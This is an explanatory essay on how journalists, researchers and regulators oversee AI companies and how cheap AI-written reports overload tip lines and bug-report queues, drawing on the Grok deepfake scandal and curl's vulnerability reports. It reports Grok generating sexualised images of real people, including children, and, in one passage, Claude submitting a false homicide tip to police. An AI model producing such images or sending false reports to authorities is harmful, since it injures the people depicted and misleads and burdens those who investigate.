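# AI Oversight and the Public Information Environment

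## Who checks AI companies from the outside, and what information do they rely on?

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the scrutiny of AI companies and their systems by journalists, independent researchers and government regulators whom the companies do not control, and by insiders who pass information to these outsiders. AI companies also test their own products and publish some of the results, but outsiders have exposed many of their failures.

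Outsiders depend heavily on what other people tell them. A newspaper has a tip line, a software firm has a form for bug reports, and a regulator invites the public to comment on its plans. These are reporting channels, which bring claims to someone who can check them or act on them, and almost anyone can write to most of them. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made it easy to send these channels convincing material that is false or that the sender never checked. The damage depends on who receives the material and what other information they have.

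### The four overseers

An employee of an AI company may see internal test results, staffing levels, or messages in which managers decided to release a product over someone's objections. Outsiders rarely see any of this without help. But whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing, cannot force anyone to act. They need a reporter or an official who believes them and can act on the information, and they often also need legal protection from their employer.

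Regulators can force companies to hand over information. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, can fine companies that don't answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom (2026) said in January that it can also fine a company that breaks the Act up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. But officials need to know what to ask about, and they often learn that from someone else's report. Ofcom must also show the company its provisional findings and hear its reply before deciding, so its evidence has to withstand challenge from the company's lawyers.

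Researchers mostly study AI products from the outside. They can send thousands of prompts to a public chatbot, or collect what it posts, and count the bad outputs, though that count does not show what the company's managers knew. They can also read the risk reports that some laws require companies to publish. For anything more, they need the company's cooperation or an insider's help.

Journalists see only what people are willing to show them, and they cannot make a company answer. When the BBC asked the social network X in January 2026 about sexualised images from its chatbot, X pointed to a statement its Safety account had already posted (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). The regulator Ofcom had sent X questions with a deadline a few days earlier, and X replied in time. Journalists do have an audience and habits of checking. *Holding the Line*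 (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules requiring two sources, editing and sometimes legal review. It also notes that reporters on deadline usually check their own work, and that mostly only large, well-funded organisations can afford specialist staff and tools.

### From notice to response

In a typical case, someone notices a problem and reports it, and another person checks the report. If the report is accurate, the checker publishes it, enters it in a database of AI incidents, or passes it to a body with more power. Then an authority or the market responds. Officials may investigate or pass a new law, advertisers may leave, or the company may change the product.

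Real cases skip steps and return to earlier ones, but a report that fails at any one step may go no further. The checking step seems the most vulnerable to easily produced false material, because a person has to spend time on each item before knowing whether it is worth checking.

### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X added image editing to Grok. Users then asked it in public posts to undress real people in photographs, including children, and the resulting images spread on X. This is direct evidence about AI oversight because it involves an AI company, its product and harm done with that product.

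Users could see Grok's sexualised deepfakes in their feeds, so people could notice them without a source inside the company, and the press picked them up within days. By 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, was reporting for the German outlet netzpolitik.org that Grok was still producing them and that Musk faced possible legal consequences. To gauge the scale, the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexually explicit images in eleven days, including 20,000 of children, according to Eunews. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number showing children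 at 23,000 or more.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to reply. It assessed the reply over the weekend and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom noted that X claimed to have stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. India's IT ministry had also demanded action from X in early January. *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, recorded that several governments had banned the platform.

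The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It also requires a risk assessment before a platform launches a significant new feature. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, think it more than likely that X never made one in good faith. Vergnolle read all three of X's regular risk reports and found no mention of Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

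The only inside information in the story concerns staffing. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that The Washington Post reported in February and that Vergnolle cites. The team's small size helps explain the failure, and nobody could have learned of it by prompting the chatbot. But the public learned of it after Ofcom and the Commission had opened their cases.

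The early steps were quick, and according to X, the product changed within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but the later steps have been slow. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law. Ofcom had narrowed the case after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The same article cites Reuters findings that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people when the user said those people had not consented. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

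This delay comes from disputes over procedure, not from doubtful evidence. Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission's unit for digital services and platforms, told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in January that companies dispute "whether we have used the right procedural vehicles", not whether Grok made illegal content (Andrews, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*). Even perfectly reliable public information would not resolve that dispute.

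### Did the scandal cause the EU's ban?

A ban added by amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider may still sell an image generator that has adequate safeguards against such use. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

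The order of events suggests that Grok mattered a great deal. The Commission proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025, weeks before the scandal, chiefly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both had to approve the proposal, and they added the ban later. After the scandal, MEPs from across the political groups asked the Commission whether the AI Act already prohibited nudification apps, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. The Parliament's lead negotiators still left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The member states added one to their own position at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole proposal, as Bertuzzi (2026)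 first reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*. Parliamentary committees backed a ban about a week later, and the Parliament passed the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

There is also some testimony about what would have happened otherwise. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act, wrote that member states had treated bans as "almost toxic" in those talks. Caroli thought it would have taken "a massive cross-country scandal" for them even to consider one of this kind. Andrews quotes the remark in a January report, published before either the Council or the Parliament had adopted a ban, so Caroli wrote it without knowing the outcome.

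However, the problem predated Grok. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, points out that small "nudifier" apps had spread for years and caused repeated scandals. None had led to an EU-wide ban on the tools. Grok drew far more attention, and it arrived while a suitable law was open for amendment. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived a gap in the law and saw the amending package as an opportunity to fill it. The EU would probably not have banned these tools in 2026 without Grok, and if there had been no package, it might have spent another year or two looking for a law that could include the ban.

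The resulting ban also matches the Grok scandal only loosely. Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, and Seck and Maier noted in March that the drafts would not necessarily cover those. National authorities have to enforce the ban, but 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

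### The claim and its two forms

People who worry about fake tips and flooded inboxes often rely on a more general claim, that outside oversight of AI depends on a healthy public information environment. "Healthy" can mean roughly that people can usually find out, without too much effort or expense, whether what they read or receive is true. The claim has a weaker and a stronger version, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude the other.

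The strong form of the claim is that oversight fails without such an environment. Overseers can no longer tell real reports from false ones, or can't convince anyone else, and serious misconduct mostly goes unanswered. The weak form is that oversight continues, but checking takes longer and needs more staff, and overseers reject or never read some real reports.

Longer queues and higher costs are consistent with both forms of the claim, so they cannot show which is correct. The strong form would require evidence that well-founded cases regularly fail because nobody can establish the facts, even when overseers put more effort into checking, and that channels do not recover after they break down.

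The Grok case counts somewhat against the strong form of the claim. Although X was filling up with synthetic images, millions of them if the campaigners' estimate is right, a formal investigation began less than three weeks after the new feature appeared. But this case was about as easy as oversight gets, because the evidence was public and plentiful, and anyone who doubted it could type the prompt while the feature still worked. There is also a selection problem, because a case in which the chain broke at the second link would not have produced a scandal to study.

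In a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote about "epistemic security", meaning the protection of the processes by which a society produces, shares and assesses reliable information. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, argues that generative AI makes persuasive falsehoods cheaper to produce while authenticity gets harder to check, so too little checking gets done. Schellmann and colleagues add that the sources a reporter checks against, such as a website or a voice on the phone, may now be fabricated too, so the reporter must verify them first. Salomé Viljoen, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how fakes can imitate what is real, discredit it and drown it out.

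These arguments are about democracies, newsrooms and audiences, so we would need separate evidence to know whether the same forces weaken oversight of AI companies. Schellmann and colleagues drew their arguments from a one-day workshop of practitioners, which is good evidence of what people are struggling with but poor evidence of how often checking fails.

### Authentication and verification

Checking involves two jobs, which Schellmann and colleagues distinguish using a photograph that appears to show part of a missile outside a school in Israel. Authentication means establishing whether the item is what it is said to be, in this case whether a camera took the picture or somebody generated it. Verification means establishing whether claims about what the item shows are true, in this case whether the metal is a fragment of an Iranian missile and whether it fell there on the day in question.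 An authentic photograph still needs verification because its caption can be false. New York Times journalists consulted experts about the fragment's origin.

In AI oversight, too, whether a document is authentic is a separate question from whether it is accurate. A reporter might receive a memo stating that an AI company ignored a failed safety test. The memo may be forged, or it may be real but written by someone who was mistaken about the test. The company can call the memo a forgery even if it is real, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

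The complaint about Grok's images was that they were fake photographs, so an overseer had to verify that Grok had made them, not that they showed real events. This was easy because the chatbot's own account on X had posted them publicly. Most inside information comes without such clear evidence of its source.

### Evidence from other fields

Some of the evidence on how AI-written material affects reporting channels comes from outside AI oversight, such as from software security, where outsiders report exploitable flaws, and from public consultations on subjects such as air-quality rules. Like a newspaper's whistleblower line, these channels receive messages that take little effort to send but much more to read, and they have a limited number of readers. If a flood of machine-written reports wears out the people who sort them in one channel, it could do the same in another.

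However, the rates for bug-report forms don't carry over to newspaper tip lines. A programmer can often check a reported software flaw by running the code, but there is no such test for a claim about what executives knew last spring. This suggests that the same volume of junk would cause more trouble for tip lines than for bug-report forms. But tip lines may attract less junk, because newspapers mostly don't pay for tips, while some software firms pay for valid reports, which gives strangers a reason to send in hundreds of guesses. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

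A consultation on air quality is even less similar to AI oversight. Many of the comments are opinions about a proposed rule, which the agency has to consider but need not prove true or false. A fake comment mainly misleads officials about who supports the rule or makes a useful technical objection harder to find, whereas a fake leak accuses someone of something. Findings from either field can therefore show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but estimating the size of its effect in AI oversight requires cases in which the report was about an AI company or system.

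## How can false reports weaken a channel even when nobody believes them?

A newspaper that correctly rejects every fake tip still spends staff time on each one. If enough fakes arrive, the staff run out of time and some real tips go unread, even though nobody believed a fake. A small model shows how this happens and what determines the size of the loss. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

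### A channel with 60 hours a week

Suppose N reports arrive in a week and a share p of them are real. A real report takes v hours to handle, because someone has to confirm it and pass it on, and a false one takes f hours to reject. The workload in hours is

N(pv + (1 − p)f).

The staff have H hours. If the workload is H hours or less, they handle every report. If it is more, and they take the reports in random order, they handle a share equal to H divided by the workload. On average, that share is the same for real and false reports.

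Let v be 6, f be 2 and H be 60. The table compares a normal week with two kinds of flood.

| Week | Real reports | False reports | Hours needed | Share handled | Real reports handled | Real reports waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Normal week | 3 | 17 | 52 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| (b) Junk flood | 3 | 51 | 120 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (c) Mixed flood | 9 | 51 | 156 | 38% | 3.5 | 5.5 |

In the normal week, the staff have eight hours left over, enough to reject four more false reports. In the junk flood, the number of false reports triples. The staff recognise them as well as ever, but half of the real reports don't get through that week. If the flood continues, the backlog grows by 60 hours of work every week, and after a month the staff are four weeks behind.

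In the mixed flood, people have also used AI to find real problems, so real reports have tripled too. The validity rate, the share of reports that turn out to be real, is back at 15%, as in the normal week. The channel now delivers 3.5 real reports instead of 3, but another 5.5 are waiting, so a manager who watched only the validity rate would wrongly conclude that the trouble was over. Rejecting false reports faster would help, but the nine real ones alone take 54 of the 60 hours, so the staff would have to reject each false report in about seven minutes to finish on time.

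Something like the mixed flood seems to have happened at Microsoft, though this evidence comes from software security, not AI oversight. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) repeats figures from a conference talk about the company's queue for reports of security flaws. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw did not exist. At one hour each, the empty reports would take about 2,400 hours a month, the full working time of about 15 engineers. The figures are second-hand and don't include how many hours Microsoft had available, so we can't work out how many real reports had to wait.

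The model counts reports, but overseers care about problems, and several people may report the same problem. In the junk flood, a problem that only one person reports has a 50% chance of getting through that week. If five people report it separately, the chance that the staff reach at least one report is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Overload is therefore much more likely to hide a failed safety test that only one employee knows about than something like Grok's images, which anyone on X could see.

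### Reading order and faster checking

Real staff open messages from people they know or start with whatever looks most urgent, rather than reading at random. If they could recognize the three real reports at a glance, they would need only 18 hours to handle them all. If they always began with the most polished reports, and the fakes were more polished, they could spend the whole 60 hours on 30 fakes and reach none of the real ones. The model's average of 1.5 real reports handled is halfway between these extremes.

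In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show that the order can be far from random. They studied 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects. When an AI tool had discovered the bug, the project's maintainers replied to fewer than 20% of the reports within 30 days. Of 160 such reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. Liu and colleagues think maintainers pass over these reports because the reports often describe a possible fault that no user has run into, and because there may be nobody to answer questions about it.

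The rejection time f also varies. Ellis notes that obvious junk is quick to close, whereas a plausible report can take a skilled person an hour to rule out. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why companies reject bug reports, describes maintainers spending hours disproving credible-sounding claims. So more plausible fakes do damage even if their number stays the same. If each false report in the junk flood took three hours instead of two, the workload would rise to 171 hours, and only about one of the three real reports would get through.

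But AI also reduces the work of checking. Liu and colleagues found that the share of maintainers' replies involving AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, mostly for investigating code and suggesting fixes. Journalists use AI in similar ways. Schellmann and colleagues mention that many newsrooms used AI tools to search the Epstein files. In the model, halving both v and f cuts the time needed for the junk flood to exactly 60 hours, so the staff can finish, but the mixed flood still takes 78 hours.

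Whether such gains last depends on how senders respond. Economists have mostly studied this in scientific peer review, where authors submit papers and a limited number of experts check them. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), better checking technology and a more informative first screening both increase how much knowledge reviewers can verify, but the number of researchers is fixed. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) lets the number of submissions change. Faster checking then does not necessarily shorten the queue, because writing tools may increase submissions faster than AI increases checking capacity. Better screening also deters some weak submissions, so the queue could grow or shrink.

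False reports may also lead to more false reports. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) argues that overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which gives weaker papers a better chance, so researchers submit more of them and the overload gets worse. The same could happen wherever senders gain when a bad report is accepted by mistake, so channels that pay for reports are more at risk than unpaid tip lines.

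### What a quick first screen can do

Staff who face a flood will probably glance at each report and read only those that look credible. Suppose this quick screen lets through 90% of real reports and 20% of false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a report is real if it passes:

0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)).

When p is 15%, 44% of the reports that pass the screen are real. Out of 1,000 reports, 150 are real and 135 of those pass, along with 170 of the 850 false ones. When p is 5%, only 45 real reports pass, along with 190 false ones, so the share that are real drops to 19%. The screen is equally accurate in both cases, but a report that passes it deserves much less confidence when p is 5%. These values of p are realistic for at least one channel. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of valid reports sent to the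 software project curl fell below 5% and later recovered to around 16%.

If fakes improve so that 50% of them pass instead of 20%, and p is still 5%, the staff read 475 false reports alongside the 45 real ones. The share of passing reports that are real falls from 19% to 9%.

Such a screen is still worth having. In the junk flood, the original version cuts 54 reports to about 13, which take less than 37 hours to handle. Even with ten minutes added for each glance, the staff finish on time, and an average of 2.7 real reports get through instead of 1.5. With the better fakes, the reports that pass take 67 hours to handle, not counting the glances, and at most about 2.4 real ones get through.

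The screen also rejects 10% of real reports, and nobody will look at those again. Ellis, who helped build the queues at Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports for other firms, says the designers put avoiding such false negatives ahead of almost everything else. A skilled person therefore spent time on every plausible report. Ellis still defends the principle, but it worked only while plausible false reports were rare.

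### Why effort used to count as evidence

A quick screen has to rely on something visible at a glance, such as length, detail or good writing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why a visible feature like these can be evidence of a hidden one, using the example of hiring. An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Education distinguishes more productive applicants from less productive ones only if getting it takes the more productive ones less money, time and strain overall. Otherwise both groups would make the same choice about education.

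In Spence's example, weaker workers are worth 1 to the employer and stronger workers are worth 2. Getting y of education costs a weaker worker y and a stronger worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers don't get y* of education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and stronger workers do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the groups apart.

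If a new tool cut the weaker group's cost to y/2 as well, no standard would separate the groups, because y* would have to be above 2 to keep weaker workers out and below 2 to attract stronger ones. If the tool instead cut both groups' original costs to a tenth, a standard between 10 and 20 would still work, but the stronger workers would have to study ten times as much. The signal depends on the difference in cost between the groups, and it can survive a general fall in costs, but only with much more signalling.

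In a reporting channel, length and detail signal that a report is real, much as education signals ability to employers. An engineer who watched a safety test fail can write down the date, the software version and the names of the people in the room. A forger has to invent all this and keep it consistent with whatever the reader can look up. Generative AI helps much more with inventing details than with remembering them, so it narrows the difference in effort that made detail informative. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research on software flaws, says that good writing often used to go with careful analysis, and that the hard part now is telling whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw.

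Honest senders can respond by putting more work into their reports. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which easier imitation forces able people to produce more impressive work to stand out, and this extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. Achim adds that someone then has to check the more ambitious work. For a reporting channel, this would mean longer reports and a higher v.

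Vaccari's able senders can also offer evidence that AI can't replace as easily, such as a supervised work trial. A bug reporter's nearest equivalent is a set of steps that reproduces the fault. Liu and colleagues found that when people used AI to reproduce and test a bug, the odds that maintainers confirmed it were 2.25 times as high, but using AI to write the report made no significant difference. About 51% of reports involving AI were highly complete, against 34% of the others, but they were no more likely to be valid. Completeness still predicted validity across the whole collection. That is weak reassurance, because only 2.5% of the reports showed signs of AI use, so the pattern mostly describes reports that people wrote themselves.

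The clearest measurements come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. Before AI writing tools became common, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another improved the applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

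*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that, on the same website, the link between tailoring a cover letter and being contacted by an employer weakened by 52% after the site introduced its own AI writing tool. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters those were, so people who wrote their own lost much of the benefit of tailoring them.

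The employers then put more weight on applicants' past work on the site, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. A similar shift would be awkward for AI oversight, because an employee who exposes an employer may do so only once and so can't build up a record the way a security researcher can over dozens of reports. Spence's model is about senders like this employee, who appear too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty.

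### When honest reporters stop writing

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how bad goods can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. In one example, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both could gain from any sale. But at a price of P, only owners who value their cars at P or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth P/2 to its owner and three quarters of P to a buyer, so nobody will pay P. Lowering the price drives away the owners of the best remaining cars, and the same problem returns until nobody trades. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the loss of honest business as well as the losses of people who get cheated.

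In a reporting channel, readers' willingness to take a report seriously plays a part similar to that of price in a market. Honest reporters spend an evening writing a report, and some risk their jobs. If readers treat every unfamiliar report as a probable fake, honest reporters get the same reception as forgers. Some will then decide that reporting isn't worth the trouble, while a forger who can send hundreds of reports for almost nothing has little reason to stop.

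Suppose one of the three honest reporters in the junk flood gives up. The staff save only 6 of their 120 hours, but the chance that a report that passes the original screen is real falls from 21% to 15%, so readers have reason to be more suspicious of the two honest reporters who remain. In Akerlof's market the owners of the best cars leave first, and here the first to leave may be the people with the most to lose, such as current employees, who are also the most likely to have inside information.

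The comparison with used cars is imperfect. Staff who spend six hours on a report will often discover whether it is real, while Akerlof's buyers can't inspect a car properly before paying. Some people also report wrongdoing out of a sense of duty and will put up with a poor reception. Even in theory, a channel need not collapse. Bergstrom and Gross think it unlikely that peer review would unravel completely, and in Galdin and Silbert's simulation the hiring rate fell by just 1.5%, although employers chose worse workers.

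There is also little direct evidence on how many honest reporters leave. Ellis lists "the researcher who learns your queue isn't worth the effort" among the consequences of a false negative, a judgement based on long experience, but gives no count. The argument makes it likely that some honest reports are lost, but doesn't show how many.

### Deceived, overloaded or disbelieved

False reports can harm a channel in three ways: staff may believe a false report, never reach a real one because they are overloaded, or read a real one and reject it. The remedies conflict, so it matters which of these is happening. Hiring more staff relieves overload. A stricter screen reduces both deception and overload, but it leads staff to reject more real reports. Deposits and similar entry rules can also deter honest people from reporting.

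Deception leaves the most visible traces, such as retractions and collapsed investigations. A hoax about a food-delivery app, for instance, became public knowledge because someone exposed it. Counting retractions gives only a minimum count of deceptions, since a successful fake stays on the record. A better test is to recheck from scratch a random sample of the reports a channel accepted.

An overloaded channel's records show a growing backlog and a longer wait before anyone opens a report. They don't show how many of the unopened reports are real, so someone has to read a random sample of them. If a scandal becomes public some other way, searching the backlog can also show whether anyone had warned about it earlier.

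Disbelief is harder to detect because a report rejected out of distrust is still recorded as read and closed on time. A second reader could review a random sample of rejected reports without being told they were rejected. The channel's operators could also give staff equally accurate test reports under the names of known and unknown senders. If staff reject more of the unknown senders' reports, they are relying on reputation and losing true information. Neither method can find reports that people were too discouraged to send, so the operators would also have to ask people who once sent good reports why they stopped.

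In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic told Philadelphia police that its model Claude had sent a false homicide tip through a police website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a filter had already removed the tip as spam before any detective saw it. The tip therefore neither misled detectives nor took up their time when it arrived. But the same filter may also remove real tips from frightened witnesses, and the police could find out only by reading what it blocks.

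## What happened when AI-written reports flooded vulnerability disclosure?

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about thirty billion copies. The project publishes every security report once it has dealt with it, whether or not the report was real, while police forces and newspapers rarely let outsiders read the tips they reject. Stenberg has also described the flood of reports as it happened, in blog posts and a weekly email. These records make curl the best-documented case of AI-written material overloading a reporting channel, though the evidence comes from software security and not from AI oversight.

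### How coordinated disclosure works

Announcing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it tells attackers where to look. Researchers and software makers therefore usually follow a routine known as coordinated disclosure, in which they keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a serious flaw goes through five steps:

1. The person who found the flaw describes it in a private report on HackerOne, a website that many organisations use to receive such reports. Only the reporter and curl's security team can read it.
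2. Someone on the team replies, and the team tries to reproduce the problem, ideally by running a short program (a "reproducer") that came with the report. If the team rejects the report, it explains why.
3. If the flaw is real, the team rates it as low, medium, high or critical and works on a fix with the reporter.
4. The team drafts an advisory telling users what is wrong and which versions it affects. It also gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.
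5. The team releases a corrected version of curl and publishes the advisory with it.

In September 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described the work of curl's seven-member team. They dismissed most reports quickly, but assessing a report could take several members a few hours to a few days. Handling a real report takes five steps, and false reports are dropped at the second.

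### The slop of 2025

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty that paid from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. Over almost seven years, researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In the early years, more than 15% of reports were valid. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and the share that were valid fell below 5%. At three or four reports a week, the team could expect a valid one every five or six weeks.

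One report from May 2025 described a supposed new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. It included a demonstration program and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg told a conference that the function blamed in the report did not exist in curl and that the debugger output was invented. He admitted wasting "far too much time" on the report. Steps for reproducing a fault are good evidence only after somebody has tried them, so when a sender makes them up, the recipient has to do the testing.

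Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He added a question to the form about whether reporters had used AI, and they answered honestly for three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open another account the next day. Public ridicule worked a little. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, and it moved its reporting page from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code.

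### Better reports, and more of them

On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but within weeks far fewer reports were arriving. GitHub suited the team badly, partly because it offered no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without offering a bounty, and from then on the reports were different. Stenberg announced in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The table combines figures from the blog and the weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

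| Period | Reports received | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% of reports |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week (in September) | Less than 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | 12 confirmed halfway through a release cycle |
| July 2026 | Reporting form closed | – |
| First week of August | 7 | 1 |
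| Mid-October | About 10 a day for several days | 13 awaiting publication on 24 October |
| 5 November | 45 in one email from Anthropic | 5 |
| Week to 21 November | 8 | 0 |

The validity rate in April was about what it had been before the slop, but there was more work to do. At seven reports a week, a 15% validity rate meant about one real vulnerability a week, at least six times as many as in 2025. It also meant about six reports a week that were not vulnerabilities, compared with a little over three before. Many of those six were still useful, since around 43% of the reports that curl received in 2026 described an ordinary bug, which needs fixing but gives an attacker nothing to exploit. If reports of ordinary bugs counted as valid, the validity rate would be well over half.

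Better reports also take longer to handle, Stenberg (2026) noted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk in October that put the work at hours to days per report. They often run to hundreds of lines, and several people who have run the same tools may send the same finding. In *The pressure*, written in the spring, Stenberg described spending almost every day on the queue. Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about these working hours for the first time.

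The team then closed the form for all of July. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that even an emergency would have to wait until August unless the person reporting it had a paid support contract. The maintainers felt relieved within days. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reported that no urgent vulnerability had needed a CVE number during the break and that no new customers had bought support contracts to get around the closure.

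Stenberg had expected an avalanche when the form reopened on 3 August. The first report came after half an hour, but only seven arrived that week, according to *Daniel's week* of 8 August. At the spring rate, about thirty would have arrived in July. Some people may have lost interest or stopped looking when they had nowhere to send their findings, and others may have waited longer to report. By early September curl again had a long queue of reports, mostly from the security firm Aisle. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out any flaw that somebody found in July and never reported.

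The next serious report came on 15 September, when a researcher at Anthropic reported a vulnerability that the company's AI scanning service had helped to find. Under unlikely conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They rated it high severity, curl's first such rating since October 2023. If the researcher had found the flaw at the start of July, they would have had to wait a month for curl's reporting form to reopen.

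This case also counts against ignoring every report written with AI, as people who object to AI often advise Stenberg to do. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) pointed out in October that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. A rule against AI would have rejected all of them, including the report of the 15 September flaw.

In October the reports came faster than ever. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and it handles only the worst ones in secret. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributed the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. The team hoped that volunteers would share the work, and many newcomers did start sending fixes. In exchange, curl accepted a small loss of security, because attackers can now read about minor flaws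 before users have a corrected version.

Anthropic's 45 findings arrived ten days later, after curl had signed up for the scanning service. Curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the remaining finding had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had become stricter since the spring about what it counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% validity rate is not directly comparable with the higher rate from that period.

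The flood continued into early December. *Daniel's week* of 5 December mentions another 25 findings from Anthropic, which the team put off until after its next release, and 19 vulnerabilities due for publication with that release. Those 19 bring the year's total to 88, after the 45 that curl had published by mid-September and 24 more in October. In May the project had forecast 55, and the bounty had brought in 87 in its whole existence.

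Curl has kept up with the reports it confirmed, and the flaws it fixed were real. Its reporting channel survived the flood, but with a month's closure, less secrecy and exhausted staff. This fits the weak form of the claim about oversight much better than the strong form. In the weak form, the work continues but takes more effort and time.

### Why did the slop stop?

Stenberg suspected that people were sending slop for the money. The timing fits, since the slop faded soon after the payments stopped.

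But bounties alone do not seem to explain the rise in reports. HackerOne told Stenberg that reports to curl rose sharply in the year before its bounty ended, while other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received about as many as before or slightly fewer. A project that had never paid for reports still saw a 600% rise, according to a member of the audience at Stenberg's conference talk. Stenberg does not know why curl fared worse than the other projects with bounties, but its fame may have made it an obvious target for beginners who asked a chatbot to find a security problem.

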